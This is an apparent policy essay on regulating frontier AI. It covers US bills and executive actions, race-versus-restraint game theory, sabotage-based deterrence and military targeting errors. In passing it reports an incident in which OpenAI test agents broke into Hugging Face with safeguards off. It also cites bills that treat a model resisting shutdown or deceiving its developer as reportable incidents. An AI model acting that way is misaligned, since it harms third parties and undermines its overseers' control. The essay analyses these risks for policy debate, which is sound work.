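In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state must be able to justify its restrictions to people who reasonably reject the beliefs behind them. Their example is California's 2024 AI safety bill. Some companies opposed it to protect their own interests. Some scholars, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, opposed it because they thought the government was overstepping its authority, since its reasons could persuade only people who already shared the bill's unstated premises.

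This is a strong argument against, for example, banning a researcher from publishing a model that may never hurt anyone. It is weaker when a company's experiments put others at risk. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test, so a rule about how OpenAI contains its agents would protect Hugging Face's freedom while limiting OpenAI's. Supporters of such a rule would not need a forecast either, because the break-in has already happened.

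Narayanan and Kapoor also want policy to be robust, which means it should help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. In the example, incident reporting is robust because it gains 2 units whatever the risk, but the licences are not because they lose 6.9 units if the risk is low. The effects of a rule are as uncertain as the risk itself. The testing rule in the example cuts the chance of catastrophe by a tenth, but a real government would have to guess that figure and might even be wrong about whether the rule lowers or raises the chance.

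But a robust policy can still be far too weak. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the expected loss is 100 units, and the reporting rule in the example does nothing to reduce it. A government that adopted only policies worth having at zero risk would be badly prepared if the risk turned out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, since they want governments to fund research on the risks, monitor how people use AI and how it fails, and be ready to change course.

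### Policies both sides can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor describe measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection as "no regret" policies. They give the same label to more technical expertise in government, defences against known threats, and support for institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press. They hope people with very different views of AI can agree on all of these.

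That hope seems reasonable. In June 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* quotes two advocacy groups that support the bill. One worries that AI will learn to improve itself and evade human oversight, the other that a model could launch a cyberattack or help to build a biological weapon. The incidents on Moran's list include a model resisting shutdown. If that never happens, as a sceptic may expect, developers will have nothing to report and the clause will add very little to their work. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that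 disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

The two sides disagree about whether such measures are enough. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, in which the groups warned that transparency would fall short without binding federal standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies as well as groups that work on AI safety.

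The two sides disagree about licensing, limits on open-weight models, and pauses in development. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise on these would work. Keeping AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would give more power to the companies and governments that control it. Spreading AI widely would have the opposite effects. They favour open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one, and they acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. This part of their programme therefore depends on their forecast that AI will remain a normal technology, just as a pause depends on the premise of catastrophic risk.

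### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Nonproliferation policy limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

Nonproliferation of AI is modeled on the control of nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that keeping those weapons rare has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force. These efforts have worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no comparably scarce physical ingredient. The methods for building models are well known, and other states can match the best models within months. As training becomes cheaper, a government would have to watch more people to enforce the same limit.

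Advanced computer chips are the nearest thing to uranium, and the United States restricts their export. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a modest intervention that cannot keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation for long. Recent events suggest that the restrictions are being evaded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In November the Commerce Department also had to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad.

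Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation can create its own dangers. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it everywhere, as the writers of computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce may also neglect its other defences, so a single leaked model could do great damage.

They would rather strengthen the likely targets. Computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and the remedy was better software, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and defenders have benefited because anyone can use them. For biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders better, and governments could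 track dangerous materials. These measures would work against terrorists whether or not they used AI.

Resilience is less convincing where attackers have a lasting advantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they have one in biology, and says severe risks there may be much harder to manage than cyber risks. A software company can send out a patch overnight, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little so far to build resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer resilience, but say policymakers who don't invest in it now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

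A few months' delay could be useful in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access to new models would give defenders time to prepare, but they object to treating the delay as the main defence.

### When is an intervention extraordinary?

The later essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson praised the normal technology view and agreed that it fits the economic evidence so far, since US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He then asked what would happen if the view was wrong. If AI learned to build better AI by itself, he wrote, it could quickly develop capabilities that would strain the economy, the law and systems of government. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson argued that AI has dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, so the government must pass "extraordinary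 regulations" that keep some products off the market.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their case on misuse never relied on slow adoption, only on defenders being able to keep up. They also define what Derek Thompson left vague. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it:

- restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, instead of harm that has occurred;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
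- bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Supporters of such measures also need to say where they would stop, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where researchers can travel.

The US has backed away from broad limits on information and software before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped the export limits, and encryption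 now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an AI agent, unlike a bomb manual, can write the code for an attack and run it.

The marks fit misuse better than loss of control. If a terrorist uses a model to design a weapon, a rule on the developer burdens a company that did not intend the harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had designed the test, switched off the safeguards and run the agents. A law on how developers contain such tests would respond to harm that has already occurred and apply to those responsible, so it would not be very extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

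### Amodei's case for binding rules

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, shows how someone can accept the premise and still be wary of regulating early. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 he expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell exactly how. He feared that detailed laws would impose pointless work and miss the worst risks. Anthropic had repeatedly run into this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He says unimportant requirements on a rigid list could easily take up 95% of the effort. The company therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better rules later.

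By June he thought that evidence existed, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown how much frontier models could threaten computer security. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only for those dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

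This proposal has two of the three marks. It would stop some releases before any harm occurred, and where the danger is misuse, it would burden developers because of what others might do. But Congress would have to pass it, and courts and voters could hold officials to its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining objection would be that blocking one company's model achieves little if a similar one is freely available a few months later. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the proposal, since a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a new competitor.

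Amodei has since gone further, calling for slower progress in AI on 12 September and publishing a more detailed plan on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the plan includes risk assessments before training begins, independent evaluators inside companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successor. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who shares Amodei's fears, answered that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

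### What the Trump administration did

The US government's actions on AI in 2026 don't fully match its beliefs. On 14 September President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Yet three months earlier his administration had intervened in AI more forcefully than any before it.

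Early in June, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. It also told agencies to develop classified tests and set up a clearinghouse for the government and companies to share information about security flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor had heard rumours of such an order and ranked it fairly low on their scale, since it was voluntary and could give defenders more time. The case for it doesn't require the premise, because a bank would benefit from an early warning of flaws in its software even if no AI system could ever cause a catastrophe.

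Later that month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to revisit the matter.

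The export controls had all three marks of an extraordinary intervention. They restricted access because of what the models might enable, they fell on the developer and its customers, and they came from the executive branch without new legislation. Someone who accepts the premise has as much reason to object as a sceptic does, because a developer can't prepare for an unpublished standard. In the August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office, senators asked the administration what process and standards it used to decide that a model was too risky.

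The White House showed companies a draft of its voluntary standards in July but had not published it by the end of the month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals for regulating frontier models were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

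The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report incidents, with independent organisations checking the work of the largest companies. Both sides can accept most of these requirements. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". If no such risk appears, this power will do little harm, so sceptics can tolerate it more easily than a rule that delays every model. They could still worry that an official will declare an emergency for political reasons.

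The July version would also have stopped states from adding certain rules of their own. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

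Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act depends more on the premise. It would require approval before the release of any advanced model, so harmless models would have to wait too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff gives as reasons years of warnings about an existential threat, but also Congress's failure to regulate social media. Hashim and colleagues say his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, Schiff, who takes the existential threat seriously, and Trump, who calls it a hoax, favour much the same system, although Schiff's version would have a basis in law.

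The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. A Commerce Department centre could limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated research. A speed limit is hard to justify to anyone who thinks the danger is negligible. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The case for liability does not depend on the premise, because a developer whose models never cause such harm would owe nothing. Hugging Face could have sued under such a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules based on predicted risks, but warn that the cause of a harm can be hard to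 prove and that fear of lawsuits can discourage development.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), lists loss of control as a reportable incident, and appears to make an exception for evaluations only when a model deceives its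 developer.

Licensing doesn't have to rest on the fear of catastrophe. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, has proposed requiring AI companies to hold a public charter, as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that chartered companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and would have to recognise unions and give workers a seat on the board. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing partly because it would concentrate power, whereas Jayapal wants to use it to break up power. A sceptic about catastrophe could support her plan for its effects on competition and labour. By contrast, the bill announced by Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligence makes little sense without the premise.

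None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee, where it has been since July. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, when any unpassed bill will have to start again. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January, those measures would not apply until mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027.

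## Does the premise favour a race for advanced AI or restraint?

People who think AI could soon cause a catastrophe disagree about what a country should do when a rival might build the most dangerous systems first. Amodei rejected a pause partly because a law that slows American AI companies does not slow Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues want a pause followed by an international agreement.

### The case for getting there first

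Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in his June 2024 online essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" starts from a very strong version of the premise. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of brilliant scientists and to produce a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade.

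Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition had no more troops and tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because the stronger side could track down submarines, sabotage launchers with swarms of tiny drones, and build interceptors by the thousand.

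In 2024 the best Chinese models were only about as good as those of second-tier American laboratories. Aschenbrenner still thought China could catch up, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and because American laboratories were so badly secured that it could steal their methods or models. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient robots and no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. Such a regime might never fall, so on this view losing the race could itself be an existential catastrophe.

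Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously, and uses it as another reason to race. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could stop for six months to make its systems safe, but could hardly stop at all if its lead were only two months. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because in a close race either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other could respond. He wants democracies to build a large lead and use it to impose safety rules on everyone else.

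Opponents of racing have identified another argument for it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that researchers may need powerful AI to learn how to control it, and that future systems may do much of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety work.

In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump making a similar case, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump calls the fear of an AI catastrophe a hoax, so he evidently favours a race without accepting the whole premise. Believing that AI will be transformative and that a rival might get it first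 is enough.

### How racing could backfire

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. On those assumptions, if China saw that the United States was about to build superintelligence, it would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent for good and would have a strong reason to attack first, perhaps by hacking or bombing American data centres and chip factories.

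The United States could avoid this danger if China had not noticed what was coming, but then there would be no rival to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but an adversary could spot the huge data centres and their electricity use. It could also avoid the danger if the race were so close that China still expected to win, but then it would have no spare time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing models and would be more tempted to attack if it couldn't steal them.

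Katzke and Futerman also think that the conditions for a decisive advantage are the worst ones for keeping control of AI. If AI improves gradually, other countries can keep up, so only a sudden leap would put one country far ahead. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI. Even if the AI stays under control, the few officials or executives in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their own country. That would make a coup much easier, and the United States could lose the democracy it was racing to defend.

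Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim that fast progress helps safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. Much of that work consists of tests to detect when a model is becoming dangerous, which are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Diplomacy, legislation and public debate are also hard to speed up, and a perfectly obedient AI system would not prevent a war over who controls it.

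The prediction of war is less certain than the rest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government attacking a nuclear power over software that looks harmless, and expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

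They also have a simpler objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. A two-year lead would make people safer only if the leading country's government saw the danger and wanted to use the time to improve safety. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

### A game for two states

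Even if a race would be disastrous, a state that expects its rival to race may decide to race too. A simple game shows when that choice is rational. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. Each pair of numbers gives A's result first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Trust can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing even when it is certain the other will hold back.

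Now suppose that any race brings a risk of catastrophe for both states, no matter who is racing. If that risk costs each of them 2, the results are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so neither state has a reason to abandon mutual restraint. But if B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back, so mutual racing is also stable. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma, because each state will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will.

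Whether A should hold back depends on how likely B is to do the same. If the chance that B holds back is *p*, A can expect 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, from holding back and 2*p* from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If the risk of catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by *d* instead of 2, *p* has to be above 1/*d*. When the reduction is 4, A should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that B will. When the reduction is below 1, A does better by racing whatever B does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

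Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a frightened government could still choose to race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of human extinction, but that holding back carries a 20% risk of China building it, which it considers as bad as extinction. The United States would go ahead because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections or diplomacy could reduce the 20% to 5%, it would stop by the same reasoning.

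### Which assumptions matter most?

Aschenbrenner would probably say that the second table greatly understates the harm of being left behind. If holding back while B races led to permanent subjugation, A's result might be −10 instead of −1. A would then need to be about 91% sure that B would hold back before doing so itself, compared with 50% before.

He would also dispute that one racer is as dangerous as two, since he thinks a country with a comfortable lead can be careful. Suppose a close race still lowers both states' payoffs by 2, but a race by one state lowers them by only 0.5. Racing alone then yields 3.5, compared with 3 from mutual restraint, while the state left behind gets 0.5, compared with 0 if it joins in. Each state therefore wants to race while the other holds back.

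The danger might instead grow with each additional racer. If one racer lowers both states' payoffs by 2 and two racers lower them by 4, A gets −2 by joining B's race and −1 by staying out. A should then hold back even if it is sure that B will race.

Both governments also have to believe in the danger. Suppose A accepts the premise and acts on the payoffs in the second table, while B thinks the danger is a hoax and acts on those in the first. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race as well, because racing gives it 0 and holding back gives it −1. A government can therefore be convinced that a race may end in catastrophe and still have good reason to join one.

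Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model in which one state may be ahead. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. They measure the cost of losing control of a superintelligence against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. In one version the winner takes everything and even a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. If the states are evenly matched in this version, the formulas give the following results:

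- if the cost is below about 1.6, both states race;
- if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable;
- if it is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

The results change when one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states act alike, it will pause whatever its rival does once the cost exceeds about 1.4. But the trailing state will keep racing until the cost exceeds about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the United States to pause first and expects China to follow.

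The model favours restraint by assuming that pausing is completely safe. After a pause, one of the two states still eventually builds a superintelligence that works as intended. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm as great, but their main examples are from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Trump has since dismissed the danger. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

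Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make restraint stable in another way, by lowering the payoff for racing alone. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma much like the one in the first table and lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. This makes the race worse but doesn't stop it, since a state that races alone still gets 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. They then lower the 4 to 3 because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. With that change, a state no longer gains by racing while the other holds back.

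### How good would verification have to be?

Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties assumes that a state would gain by cheating. In the second table, a state that races in secret gets 2 and a state that keeps its word gets 3, so cheating would leave it worse off. Inspectors would mainly serve to catch a government that had signed without believing in the danger, and to reassure each side that the other did believe in it.

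Katzke and Futerman conclude that imperfect verification can suffice if it makes each side confident enough, and that the worse a race would be, the less confidence is necessary. But arms control has often failed because monitoring that revealed enough to show a state was keeping its promise would also have revealed enough to weaken its defences. This problem is hardest to avoid when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and are widely used.

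AI in general is a technology of that kind, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty on all military AI to work. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence. For now, developing a superintelligence would require huge data centres that satellites can see, and a country could keep these separate from the computers that run its military software. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

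They admit that this could change if developers learn to train such systems on fewer chips, or to spread the work across many sites. Verification would then become harder just as more countries became able to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that few concrete proposals exist for punishing a state that breaks an agreement. They mention severe economic sanctions, but a government that expected to win a decisive advantage might accept that punishment.

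### Deterrence by sabotage

States that don't trust each other could rely on threats. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The threatened state would therefore try to stop the project. It might start by secretly sabotaging a model's training, then move to overt cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to start such a project. They compare the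 result to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation.

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these targets had nuclear weapons that could destroy the saboteur's cities, but China and the United States both do.

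Sabotage can change the payoffs in the first table even without a shared risk of catastrophe. Suppose a state that holds back can sabotage one that races, and successful sabotage leaves the racer with a payoff of 2 and the other state with 3. If sabotage works 60% of the time, a state that races alone can expect 2.8, which is less than it would get from mutual restraint. The threat can deter governments that do not fear losing control of AI, as long as sabotage succeeds more than half the time. But this calculation leaves out the chance that the racer retaliates.

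Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier critique from the research organisation RAND, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues instead that states can't reliably observe how close a rival is to superintelligence. A state may therefore act too late, or attack a project that was never a threat.

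Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely done serious, targeted damage by hacking, including in wartime. If AI helps companies defend their computers, cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working. Missiles would then be the only remaining threat, and one mistaken report about activity in a data centre could start a war. Deterrence is also temporary, because better chips and training methods will eventually make the largest data centres unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, since a few years of delay could be valuable if a catastrophe seemed close.

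Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If they are right, governments will consider sabotage whatever the experts recommend, so it makes sense to try to make the situation more stable. That is a good argument for hotlines and agreed limits, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would succeed.

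*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that a country can ride out an attack and has less to fear from a rival's progress. The strategy also draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers felt safer once their weapons could survive a first strike. It conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects being easy to disrupt.

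### Is there a race at all?

All these strategies assume that whoever builds the most advanced AI first gains something that others can't soon match. Sceptics doubt this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody talks about a race for GDP. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a country benefits by using it in factories, hospitals and armies, and can do so without having invented it.

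Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies affected military power. They think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn a lead in AI into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and even a brilliant design has to be manufactured. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably defeat a nuclear deterrent, because the weaker side could take countermeasures. A lead may also be hard to keep, since rivals can steal a model or copy it by training on its answers.

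Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, accepts that countries are competing but compares the contest to a pentathlon. The value of AI to a country depends on the benefit left after accidents, misuse and social disruption. On this view, a country that rushes ahead and suffers a string of disasters may do worse than one that adopts AI carefully. Safety rules would then help a country compete, so even someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible would have a reason to support them.

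The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thin. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" this story. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government believes regulation would help China. The United States doesn't consistently act as if it is in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, but one company's plan doesn't show what the Chinese government has decided.

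Talk of a race can help start one. In the second table, A races if it thinks B is more likely than not to race, even if B had planned to hold back. American officials who announce they intend to win therefore give Chinese officials a reason to compete, and the Chinese response then seems to confirm that the Americans were right.

But the comparison with electricity may not hold if AI can do AI research. Each generation of models could then build the next one faster, and a lead of a few months could grow too large for rivals to close by making good use of older models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, so the leading country might not control the systems that gave it the lead. This is a strong argument against racing, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who hopes AI will remain a normal technology.

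### What would each side need to show?

Advocates of racing would need to show that a lead can survive theft, copying and sabotage for long enough to matter, and that the winner would give up some of its lead for safety. They would also need evidence that China will race whatever the United States does, because if China's choice depends on America's, an American race could prompt China to become a rival when it otherwise would not have.

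Advocates of restraint need to persuade two governments, not only their own, that the danger is large compared with the gain from winning the race. They also have to show that inspectors could detect a forbidden project in time. The two countries could test this on a small scale by letting inspectors look for a practice training run hidden among ordinary data centres. A longer-term agreement would also have to cover the period after developers stop needing large data centres.

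Sceptics who think being first matters little have to explain why a lead would stay small once AI does much of the work of improving AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to do so. The sceptics' view will gain support if Anthropic's competitors stay as close behind as before, but it will be much harder to defend if the gap keeps widening.

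## What case for military guardrails remains without the premise?

Armed forces already use AI to help choose what to bomb, which matters even to someone who doesn't expect superintelligence and can ignore most of the arguments about racing to build it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and US records still listed it as a military site.

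*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports what officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry said went wrong. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Before the war, planners had to finalise more than 1,000 targets in a hurry. They used Maven, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data sources, which cut hours of list-making to minutes. Some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

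A person who considers AI no more mysterious than a spreadsheet could read this account and still want limits on how armies use it.

### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that modern AI is harder to test than older weapons, partly because it is brittle. A model can perform much worse when conditions differ from its training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. For example, a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert.

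Varied training data doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a developer trains a model on images from every climate but holds all its field tests in temperate parts of Europe. After each test, engineers adjust the model to improve its score. The model gets better at European conditions and may get worse in the tropics, but nobody notices because it hasn't been tested there.

War makes the problem worse, because the enemy is trying to be hard to recognise. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. The same article cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. Better software will raise that figure, but a system that is right 95% of the time on average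 could still fail badly in the place where the next war starts.

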